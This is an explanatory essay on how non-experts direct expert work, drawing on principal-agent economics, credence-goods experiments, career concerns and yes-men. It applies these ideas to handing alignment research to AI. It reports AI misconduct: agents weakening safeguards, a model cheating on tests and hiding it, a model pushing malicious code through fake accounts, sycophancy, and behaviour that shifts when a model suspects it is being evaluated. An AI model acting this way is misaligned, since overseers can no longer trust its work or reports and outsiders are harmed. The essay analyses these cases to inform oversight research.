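# How non-experts direct expert work, and which of their methods would fail with AI researchers

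## The problem of directing work you cannot judge

People who commission specialist work and are responsible for it often cannot judge it. Ministers approve vaccines and weapons, research councils fund physics, and chief executives with a background in sales approve engineers' designs. Economists study such arrangements as the principal-agent problem. In a recent and unusual case, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are giving a growing share of their research to AI systems, and the people in charge may not be able to follow all of the results.

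Suppose a transport minister, a lawyer by training, must decide whether a new railway signalling system may carry passengers. The contractor has delivered the software with a safety case, a long written argument, backed by test results, that if the system fails, no one will be hurt. The minister can read the summary, but she cannot follow the fault analysis behind it or tell a sound analysis from a poor one that uses the same terms. She therefore has no technical reason to give if she refuses approval, and it is hard to say what her approval would add.

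In the standard vocabulary the minister is the principal, the person or body that commissions work and ought to control it. The contractor is the agent, which does the work for her. An agent can be a person, a firm or an AI system. (AI companies also use the word in a narrower sense: their "agents" are models that work through tasks of many steps by themselves.)

The principal is at a disadvantage in two ways. Hidden information is something relevant to her decision that the agent knows and she does not. For example, the contractor knows that one type of sensor misreads in heavy snow. Hidden action is something the agent does, or fails to do, without her seeing it, as when the contractor's engineers skip half the tests and copy in last year's results. Textbooks usually assume that the principal would understand what she was missing if someone showed it to her. The minister might not. The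 contractor may have disclosed the sensor fault honestly and in full on page 900, and she may have read that page without understanding what the fault meant for her decision.

### Two tests of influence

Nobody disputes the minister's right to decide, which economists call formal authority. They distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. One can find out whether she has any real authority by asking two questions.

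The direction test is whether the work would have come out differently if the principal had wanted something else. Suppose the minister cares about safety above all and the contractor delivers a very safe system. If the contractor would have built the same system for a minister who cared only about punctuality, she got what she wanted by luck and did not direct the work.

The error test is whether anyone would have stopped a serious error. That person can be an inspector the minister has never met, as long as the inspector's objection actually holds up the trains.

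A principal can pass either test and fail the other. A homeowner who asks her architect for more light and gets larger windows has directed the work, but she never learns that the beam above them is too thin. A hospital board that suspends a surgical unit after an outside auditor reports a problem has stopped an error, though it may never have directed how the surgeons operate.

Both tests concern what would have happened, so one finished job can't settle either of them. The evidence has to come from comparisons, such as studies of principals who wanted different things from similar agents, or of errors planted deliberately to see who would catch them. A long record without visible accidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because a principal whose agents hide their mistakes well would have the same record.

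### Wentworth's ignorant client

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It includes training methods, tests for deception, and tools for examining what happens inside a model. Developers plan to hand much of this work to AI because safety work at human speed will fall behind if AI speeds up the rest of AI research. A company can also start a thousand copies of a model far more easily than it can hire a thousand trained alignment researchers. Optimists think that if today's researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they would probably also succeed given a lot of AI systems of roughly human ability.

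The plan puts the developers in the minister's position, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks they will do badly. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth argues that buying thought goes this way by default when the buyer could not have done the thinking herself, and that the main bottleneck is her ignorance, more than the expert's skill.

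Wentworth describes several ways this can fail. The expert may deliver something that looks right to the client and hide its flaws, which is probably profitable. The client and expert may each wrongly believe they have understood the other. Or a well-meaning expert may ignore the muddled request, do what seems sensible, and guess the client's wishes wrongly. The sketch also assumes that the client has found a real expert. Wentworth thinks a client who knows nothing of the field is at least as likely to hire somebody equally clueless, because telling experts from confident charlatans itself takes some expertise.

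With AI, the hiring problem arises during training. Developers train models partly by having people rate answers and rewarding the model for answers like those rated highly. If the raters cannot tell expert reasoning about alignment from a fluent imitation, they will reward both, and the model will produce whichever is easier for it.

Wentworth's own example dates from the time of GPT-3, an early language model that only continued whatever text it received. Someone asks the model, "If we take the action you proposed, will we be happy with the outcome?" A colleague with tools for inspecting the model's internals reports, correctly, that the model is only working out what text usually follows such a question. The boss takes this to mean that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with the outcome. Current models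 do much more than continue text, so this exact mistake is dated, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

The most serious part of the argument is that a client who cannot judge the work cannot rely on trial and error. Engineers usually cope with ignorance by trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, but this client cannot tell when something has broken. In the terms above, she fails the error test and gets no signal that she has failed it. According to Wentworth, making the AI smarter or more honest does little about this, and a better user interface helps only if its designer already knows which misunderstandings to guard against. It does help if the client knows more, and he expects even partial knowledge to be useful. He thinks the boss in the example would have been more likely to catch the mistake if he had considered ways for AI to go wrong other than deception.

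### The reply, and what each side owes

Readers objected in the comments that this proves far too much, since people buy thinking from one another all the time, including in most office jobs. This works because it is often easier to become confident that work is right than to produce it. Anyone can see whether an iPhone makes calls, even though no single person could design one. Hardly any of the people who watched Apollo 11 could have built the rocket, but they could all see that the astronauts landed and came home. A later reviewer of the essay argues more generally that validation is easier than generation, and that a world where this was mostly false would be a peculiar one, where whoever solved alignment could not persuade anybody else of it.

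Wentworth answered that most of the successes have other explanations. Often the buyer could have done the work, or at least any one part of it. Sometimes the real purpose is to keep up appearances before other non-experts. And very often the product is standardized, so other experts notice bad work even when customers can't. Patients are easy to fool with placebos, for example, but doctors have some idea of what other doctors should be doing. As an example of bespoke work, he described a messy customer-tracking app that his uncle, who runs a septic business, paid a programmer to write.

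The uncle is an awkward example of someone failing without knowing it, though. As another commenter pointed out, people can notice that an app is slow and full of bugs without knowing how to code, and Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed. The uncle lacked a way to pick a better programmer and the money to keep trying, which is a different problem and one that money and patience can partly solve.

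An iPhone buyer can check that the phone makes calls, but she cannot check whether it leaks her messages, and if it does she may never find out. The iPhone therefore does not prove that checking work is easier than doing it. That may be true of some properties of the work, but they may not be the ones that matter most.

So Wentworth has to show more than that clients are ignorant, since nearly every client of nearly every profession is. He has to show that in alignment research, neither the client nor anyone she could call in would notice the serious errors in time to prevent harm. His opponents need more than the general truth that checking work is easier than doing it. They have to name a check for this kind of work, say who is competent to carry it out, and show that it catches the errors that matter before somebody acts on the result. Much depends on whether the task is crisp, meaning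 that it has clear criteria for success on which competent judges agree, or fuzzy, meaning that it doesn't. The mathematical comparison some commenters made, in which checking a solution takes far fewer steps than finding it, assumes that someone has already stated the problem exactly. Wentworth replied that failures in practice usually come earlier, when the client tries to say what she wants.

Some of Wentworth's opponents can also claim more competence than the client in the sketch. The people who would use an AI system's alignment ideas are mostly AI researchers and engineers, who already read papers from other laboratories and judge which ideas are useful and which are wrong. This seems a fair point about work close to what they know. It is weaker for the case Wentworth cares about most, systems considerably more capable than people, because nobody has yet had the chance to find out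 which ideas work on them.

Another objection is that the argument counts equally against every plan, because people who cannot recognize a good solution to alignment will not recognize their own either. The best answer is that people learn what to ask for by working on the problem directly, and those who hope to hand it over have often not worked on it much. One commenter who does want to automate alignment research said this description did not fit them personally, and thought the essay's argument far from decisive. But the commenter also thought people should do such research now, partly to be better placed to automate it later. The two sides therefore disagree less about practical advice than the essay's title suggests.

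### How much research AI already does

The dispute was largely hypothetical in 2023. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate.

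Google DeepMind sounded more reserved a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and humans were still involved where parts of the work were being automated. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), gave the company's internal numbers as of September. AI wrote 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of proposed changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The rest needed a person to set the direction, correct the course or rewrite core parts. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that by late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

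The two companies' percentages do not contradict each other, because OpenAI counts tasks that researchers chose to delegate and Google DeepMind counts changes to code. Neither figure measures how much researchers influenced the work. If a researcher answers three questions from a model and then approves its code, the change counts as one that needed a human. The count does not show whether different answers would have led to different code, or whether she would have spotted a serious bug.

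There is also a lot of work to check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, or about 46 hours. Runtime is a poor measure of how much valuable work the agents produce, but nobody can watch 46 hours of work a day as it happens. Hidden action is therefore normal in this research, whatever anyone's intentions. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

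Outsiders see even less. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the evaluation organization METR unusual access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. For a government or a member of the public reading the assessment, that evidence is hidden information in the literal sense that they cannot see it. METR had seen it, but reported that much of it allowed several plausible readings and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret it.

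A principal who cannot judge an agent's work cannot safely rely on the agent's own account of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which recent models were asked to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated the results, so a principal would have had to compare the results themselves with the human method's to know how well the models had done.

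The error test had a fairly clean trial in mathematics, where work is easier to check because a competent reader can go through an argument line by line and say which line is wrong. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The Rundown AI reported that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

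## Paying for results and holding experts liable

A driver who cannot judge a repair can still refuse to pay if the car breaks down again, or sue the garage. She doesn't need to assess the work, because the mechanic loses money if it fails. Economists have studied such arrangements most closely in markets for credence goods, which are services whose buyer cannot tell, sometimes even afterwards, whether they were the right ones. Car repairs, surgery and custom software are usually credence goods, unlike wine, which buyers can judge by drinking it.

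### The garage and its three frauds

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses the example of a leaking car cooler to distinguish three frauds. Sometimes a new gasket stops the leak, and sometimes the mechanic has to replace the whole cooler, which costs much more. In undertreatment, the driver needs a new cooler but the mechanic fits only a gasket, so the leak comes back. In overtreatment, she needs only a gasket but he fits a new cooler. The car runs, so she will probably never find out. In overcharging, he fits a gasket but bills her for a new cooler.

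These frauds are common. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. In another, undercover researchers took cars to garages and found that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary.

The driver has two obvious protections, liability and verifiability. Liability obliges the mechanic to provide a repair that solves the problem. Verifiability means that the driver can see which repair he did, though not whether she needed it. Asking him to put the old part in the trunk gives her some verifiability, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with this everyday advice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer argued that, under a few further conditions, either protection is enough by itself, because mechanics will then set prices that remove the temptation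 to do the wrong repair.

Suppose a gasket repair costs the mechanic 2, a cooler repair costs him 6, and a working car is worth 10 to the driver. If she can see which repair he does, he can charge 6 for the gasket and 10 for the cooler. He earns 4 either way, so he gains nothing from doing the wrong repair, and she can work this out from his prices. If she can't see the repair but he is liable for fixing the car, he cannot fit a gasket when the car needs a cooler, and fitting a needless cooler would cost him an extra 4. He therefore does the right repair but bills every customer for a cooler. Drivers expect this and look only at the higher price. The overcharging moves money from the driver to the mechanic without wasting any.

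With neither protection, the mechanic always fits the gasket and charges for the cooler. A driver who is equally likely to need either repair can expect 5 from the visit, minus the price. If she can get 1.6 by staying at home and prices are whole numbers, she will pay at most 3. He earns 1 at that price, so he closes the garage if he too can get 1.6 by doing nothing.

### What 936 students did

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory with these exact numbers on 936 students, paying them according to their profits. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. The experimenters switched four features on or off independently, creating sixteen different markets. The features were liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before. With competition,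 they could compare the prices of all four sellers and choose one, instead of facing a single seller picked at random.

In the table, efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved. Undertreatment, which liability makes impossible, is the share of buyers needing the expensive service who got the cheap one.

| Market | Neither: efficiency | Neither: undertreatment | Verifiability only: efficiency | Verifiability only: undertreatment | Liability only: efficiency | Both: efficiency |
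|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation, no competition | 18% | 53% | 16% | 60% | 84% | 81% |
| Reputation | 27% | 56% | 30% | 38% | 72% | 71% |
| Competition | 13% | 73% | 34% | 53% | 92% | 88% |
| Reputation and competition | 14% | 64% | 46% | 36% | 96% | 93% |

Every market with liability did far better than every market without it. Verifiability made no difference in the basic market, although theory had predicted that it would work as well as liability. Buyers still traded 45% of the time in the basic market with neither protection, which theory had predicted would collapse. About a quarter of the sellers in that market provided the right service in all 16 rounds, although nothing obliged them to.

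Competition lowered prices by about two units and increased trade. Without liability, competition raised efficiency only where buyers could see which service they had received, and then only to 34%. Reputation alone had little effect, as theory predicted for a game with a known last round. Where buyers had no other protection, reputation made them more willing to trade, but sellers undertreated them about as often as they did without it. However, buyers knew only their own history with a seller, so the experiment is weak evidence about professional reputations that build up in public over decades.

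Verifiability failed partly because sellers rarely set the prices that would have made them trustworthy. Only about 4% of offers gave the seller the same profit on both services. The most popular offer was 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, which looks like a fair split but earns the seller 4 on the cheap service and only 2 on the expensive one. Even when the profits were equal, sellers often gave the wrong service. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer attribute this to differences in how sellers feel about their customers' earnings. When cheating and honesty pay the same, a seller who resents a customer's gain can reduce it without losing money. Liability works whether the seller is generous, selfish or spiteful, which is useful when one cannot check an agent's motives.

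But the experiment's software enforced liability by removing the option of undertreating, with no courts involved. The 84% therefore shows the effect of a perfect guarantee, and a right to sue would do less. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets. A patient cannot prove in court that she is still in pain, and results often depend on what the customer did as well as on the expert.

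### The same market with AI sellers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the market again with copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, as both buyers and sellers. In single-round games without liability, sellers with no stated objective always chose the cheap service, whatever the buyer needed. Liability again brought every buyer into the market, and verifiability again had little effect.

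Over 16 rounds with competition and no reputation, these default sellers undertreated in nearly 100% of cases, with or without verifiability, compared with 73% and 53% for the students. Erlei and Meub then added one sentence to the sellers' instructions. When sellers were told that their only objective was to maximize the total payoff of both sides, undertreatment fell to 6% without verifiability and 3% with it. When they were told instead to care only about fairness, it fell to 2% or less.

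No law or pay scheme changes people's behavior that much. In this respect an AI seller is easier to direct than a human one, and it passes the direction test almost perfectly, since its behavior changes when the principal asks for something different. But the standard prompt told the model to find a strategy for playing the game, which may have encouraged it to play for profit, so the near-100% rate is probably weak evidence of how models treat customers elsewhere. The generous sellers also had a perfect diagnosis and knew exactly what each choice was worth to the buyer. An AI researcher with an equally good objective may still be wrong about which experiment would advance it.

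A company that directs its own AI researchers can write their instructions. A driver cannot write her garage's instructions, but she may benefit if she can read them. Erlei and Meub cite an earlier experiment by Erlei in which well-meaning human experts won business from selfish ones by handing their decisions to an AI system with an objective that customers could see.

### Who pays when an AI researcher is wrong

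An AI system owns nothing, so a court cannot usefully fine it. Liability for its work has to fall on the company that developed it or on the person or firm that used it. In some ways this is better than holding a human expert liable, because a large developer can pay for much bigger losses than a mechanic can. The developer can also retrain the model to correct the fault in every copy it runs, while a garage that loses a lawsuit has to rely on its mechanics being more careful. Liability also gives the developer a reason to test the model before selling it.

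Liability can only do this if someone notices the failure and traces it to its cause. In the experiment, buyers could tell at once from their payoffs whether the service had been sufficient. If an AI researcher's safety analysis has a gap, there may be no accident for years, or the accident may have several possible causes. The developer and the user can also dispute whether the fault lay in the user's question or the model's answer. Dulleck and colleagues also note that experts who can be sued have a reason to overtreat when their diagnosis is uncertain. A developer in that position might pile up tests that look good in court, whether or not they find errors.

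The most important case for this subject is an AI company using its own model to do its research. The company often has nobody to sue for the model's errors, because it is the developer, the user and the principal. It may still owe damages to outsiders, which gives its executives a stronger motive to catch errors but doesn't make them better at it.

Compensation also comes after the harm. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a too optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, with possibly catastrophic results. If the damage exceeds everything the company owns, the threat of liability cannot deter in proportion to the harm, and compensation cannot repair it.

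### Strong pay for the part that shows

Paying for results avoids the courts, but whoever is paying has to choose which results to pay for. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that tying pay strongly to results can make things worse when only part of the job can be measured. It discusses proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students the test answers.

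Suppose the garage owner employs a mechanic who is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and to divide the hours as the owner asks. The mechanic repairs cars and inspects brakes, and the owner can count the repairs but cannot check the inspections. The value of a day's work is 10 times the hours of repair times the hours of inspection, so neither is worth anything without the other. With four hours of each, the day is worth 160.

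Now the owner adds a bonus for repairs. A mechanic who cares only about money and finds both tasks equally tiring stops inspecting brakes, and perhaps even stays for ten hours. The owner's figures show repairs up from four hours' worth to ten, but the day's work is worth nothing. A more conscientious mechanic might do six hours of repairs and two of inspection. That day's work is worth 120, which is less than before the bonus, even though the owner's figures still show more repairs.

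Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured part of a job is essential and competes with the measured part for the same effort, as in the extreme case, the best contract of the simple kind they studied pays a fixed wage and no bonus. The result depends on those conditions. If the bonus led the mechanic to do six hours of repairs and still inspect for four, the day would be worth 240. The result also depends on the mechanic being willing to do a decent day's work without a bonus. Where the principal can separate the tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measurable ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak incentives.

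### Training as pay

Training an AI model on a score resembles strong pay for a measured task. The comparison holds even if the model wants nothing, since training reinforces whatever behavior scored well. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the 1991 model to this case. ("Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.) They assume that an AI model has limited effort to spread over several qualities of its work, that the score covers only some of them, and that a fraction λ of the model's behavior follows the score while the rest follows what the developer wants. A quality that the developer values at w and the score rewards at r gets a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. A quality outside the score gets only (1 − λ)w. If λ is one half and w and r are both 1, the measured quality gets a weight of 1 and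 the unmeasured one gets one half.

Wang and Huang conclude that some neglect of unmeasured qualities is inevitable. This follows only if λ is greater than zero, which they assume, and their proof does not show how large λ is in any real model. They expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because the number of ways to combine tools wrongly rises roughly with the square of the number of tools (ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950).

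Unlike the garage owner, a developer can often calculate from the scoring system which qualities the score overvalues before anyone uses the model. However, the calculation gives the same result for every quality outside the score, so the developer can't use it to predict which of them will suffer most. The owner can also cancel the bonus and still get a day's work, whereas a developer that stops scoring a task also stops training the model on it, and has to hope that what the model learned elsewhere carries over.

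Splitting the job is difficult too. Bowkis and colleagues observe that research tasks that look clear-cut contain many small judgements, such as which behaviors to look for and how to present the results. They also describe a problem worse than neglect, which is that training an AI on people's approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Measurements from 2026 show that models do game their scores. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports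 that the model exploited flaws in the testing software, obtained solutions it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. Somebody who saw only which tasks the model had passed would have arrived at the higher figure, which is more than twenty times the lower one.

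That test does not show whether training on scores caused the cheating. A comparison in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such evaluations, comes closer. On one benchmark, the DeepSeek-V3 model exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while a related model with additional reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, did so in 13.9%. The multitask model would predict this increase, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and the review warns against combining such rates across different tests.

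Checking for this kind of gaming is easier with AI than with people. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 realistic coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. The Swiss dental study was similar, but it needed a real patient and 180 appointments, whereas a tester can run a model through planted loopholes thousands of times. However, the dentists presumably did not suspect a test, and a model might. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "metagaming", where a model reasons about how it will be graded, and cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

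## Careers, reputation and professional duty

Most expert work goes unchecked, and no lawsuit or bonus depends on it. A structural engineer could copy last month's load calculation instead of doing a new one, and probably nothing would happen. Most engineers do the new calculation anyway. Economists explain this mainly by the engineers' need to protect their careers.

### Working for the next employer

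Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, described a worker whose contract does not tie pay to results at all. Employers would like to pay her according to her ability, but they cannot see it. They see only her output:

output = ability + effort + luck

Employers judge a worker's ability from her results. They subtract what they think a normal amount of effort would produce and treat the rest as evidence of her ability, though luck also affects it. If she works less than they assume, they mistake her lower effort for lower ability and pay her less in later years. She therefore has to make the effort they assume just to keep their estimate of her ability from falling.

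Suppose employers give each year of an expert's output the same weight as their first impression of her. One extra unit of output in her first year raises her pay by half a unit in the second year, a third in the third and a quarter in the fourth, as newer results dilute the old one. The total over a ten-year career is about 1.9 units. The same extra output in her ninth year raises her pay only in the tenth, by a tenth of a unit. Career concerns therefore discipline beginners much more than experts with settled reputations, who are often the ones ministers consult.

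The model assumes that employers can observe output, but a driver who takes a car to a garage often can't observe the mechanic's. Workers can also improve their reputations by doing anything that raises visible output, whether or not it is honest. A scientist who fabricates a striking result looks as able as one who worked for it, so ambition can make a scientist either careful or dishonest.

### Licenses, codes and colleagues

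Professionals have more to lose by cheating. A garage that cheats one driver may lose one customer, but a doctor who commits fraud may lose her license, and with it all her future income from medicine. If that income is worth $3 million and the fraud would bring her $30,000, even a purely selfish doctor will stay honest as long as the chance of losing her license is above 1%.

A professional code defines what counts as an offense. It also helps an expert refuse a client's improper request, because the client knows that other members of the profession must refuse it too. Many experts follow the code even when no one is watching, because they believe in it.

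Licensing boards and professional codes depend on colleagues who can recognize bad work. A non-expert directing an engineer does not have to judge the engineer's calculation herself, but she has to trust that other engineers will see it and object if it is wrong.

### How often scientists cheat

Scientists mostly work without licenses, but they have careers, written codes and expert colleagues, and researchers have surveyed them about fraud for decades. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled the surveys. About 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once, and about 14% knew of a colleague who had. Several people may have had the same colleague in mind, so the 14% is not a rate of fraud. The 2% is probably too low, because people who have faked data have reason not to confess, even anonymously.

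The US government had confirmed fraud by only about one scientist in 10,000, or one in 100,000, depending on the count. Even on the higher count, about 200 scientists admitted misconduct for each confirmed case. This comparison is rough, since the figures cover different groups and periods. But at anything like those odds, the selfish doctor would commit the fraud, so fear of an official finding can hardly be the main thing that keeps the other scientists honest. Colleagues don't add much deterrence, since Fanelli reports that someone took action in only about half of the cases respondents knew of.

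The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity got a higher figure with a method that hides individual answers. In a common version, everyone secretly tosses a coin. People who get heads mark "yes" whatever the truth is, and people who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 540 out of 1,000 mark "yes", about 500 of them got heads, and the other 40 are about 8% of those who answered honestly.

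*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) estimates from 6,813 responses that 8.3% of researchers had fabricated or falsified something in the previous three years (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 10.3%). It also estimates that 51.3% frequently engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices, such as leaving valid negative results unpublished or saying too little about a study's flaws. At the institutions where the response rate could be counted, only about 21% of those invited responded, so the sample may not be typical.

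In the survey, researchers who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms admitted to less fabrication and falsification and fewer questionable practices. For each standard deviation increase in how likely researchers thought reviewers were to detect misconduct, their odds of fabrication or falsification were more than a third lower. But those who expected reviewers to detect misconduct engaged in questionable practices about as often as anyone else, perhaps because reviewers can't easily tell when a paper leaves out a study's flaws. Expecting collaborators to notice misconduct had no measurable association with either kind of misbehavior. These correlations don't show that expecting to be caught prevents fraud, because someone who has already got away with fraud has learned that reviewers miss it, which would produce the same pattern.

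Pressure to publish went with more frequent questionable practices, as one would expect if career concerns reward visible output however a researcher gets it.

Peers protect the principal only if they are not taking part in the fraud. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines "paper mills", businesses that sell fabricated or very poor research articles to people who need publications. It identifies 45 editors with suspicious records among the more than 18,000 at the journal *PLOS ONE*. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. More than half of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted, and one group of editors sent most of their own submissions to one another.

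Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, compared with 15 years for all scientific publications, though some of this growth may come from people looking harder. Penalties are slow and easy to avoid. Journals had retracted only about a third of the 2,213 articles that readers had flagged for sharing images with other articles. When a major index dropped some of the journals in which one firm guaranteed publication, the firm replaced them with others. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, writes that AI is pushing the cost of producing a fake paper toward zero while peer review remains expensive, although he thinks AI can also help detect the fakes.

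### Yes-men and sycophancy

An expert can also mislead a principal without faking anything. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) analyzes workers whose pay depends on a superior's subjective judgment of their work.

Suppose a transport minister privately believes that a tunnel will cost $100 million, and her engineer has to estimate the cost. She cannot check his analysis, so she thinks better of him if his figure is close to hers. As long as he doesn't know her figure, this gives him a reason to work hard, because a careful, honest estimate of the same cost is his best chance of matching it. But if his analysis gives $140 million and he then learns that she believes $100 million, he has a reason to move his estimate toward hers. She then takes his answer as confirmation, although it is partly based on her own opinion.

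The engineer passes the direction test, since his report would change if the minister believed something else, but the minister fails the error test because nobody corrects her. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better without performance pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. It may also centralize more decisions. Watching superiors more closely is not an easy solution either. Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue in *Favoritism in Organizations* that firms often use rigid bureaucratic rules for rewards partly because monitoring supervisors' decisions creates yes-men.

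AI researchers call the equivalent behavior in models sycophancy. It can arise in a similar way, because people who rate a model's answers during training tend to prefer answers they already agree with. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, asked models to prove false statements, which they made by altering mathematics competition problems. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. In some of these cases it probably missed the error rather than deferring to the user, and newer models are much better at mathematics. But a principal who asks for evidence that her plan is safe is in a similar position to someone who asks for a proof of a false statement.

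The engineer would probably become more candid if the minister stopped rewarding him for agreement. A model learned to agree during training, so changing the stakes later may have no effect. But the minister can hide her opinion from a model much more easily than from an employee who hears office gossip. She can leave her estimate out of the question. She can also ask one copy of the model as if her estimate were $100 million and another as if it were $200 million, and see how much the answers differ. This test would not work on her engineer, because he would remember the first conversation.

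### An expert without a career

An AI researcher has no later employers to impress, so it lacks the incentive in Holmström's model. Its developer can withdraw or retrain it after bad work, but a model that acted to avoid this would have as much reason to hide its errors as to prevent them. The developer has a reputation and could hold a license, but either would affect the model's work only if the developer noticed problems and changed the model.

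A career also produces a track record, which helps principals decide whom to trust. A model can build one much faster than a person can, because thousands of copies with identical weights can together do more jobs in a week than an engineer does in a lifetime. But the record covers only one version of the model, and it is weak evidence about the next, which may behave differently even if it was trained in a similar way.

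Developers do rely to some extent on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses it as one reason for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current models. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

### Running the same expert again

A principal can give a model the same task many times and count how often it misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, did this by accident. In July 2026 it found that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts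 to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that test is probably between 11% and 35%. An employer who gave the job to a human expert would see it done once, and at a 21% rate would have roughly a four in five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

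The evidence for this advantage is strong, because anyone with access to the model and the test can repeat the test. The principal can also vary one condition at a time, such as the client's stated opinion or whether the model believes anyone is monitoring it. However, repetition makes the rate more precise only for the situation tested, so 43 runs will mislead her as badly as one if the model behaves differently in real work.

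### A model that suspects a test

This concern is real because current models often consider that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* had reported a figure of about 29% of transcripts for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The two numbers come from different tests, so they do not establish a trend.

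A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how this awareness affects behavior by examining the model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found evidence linking an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or by how much.

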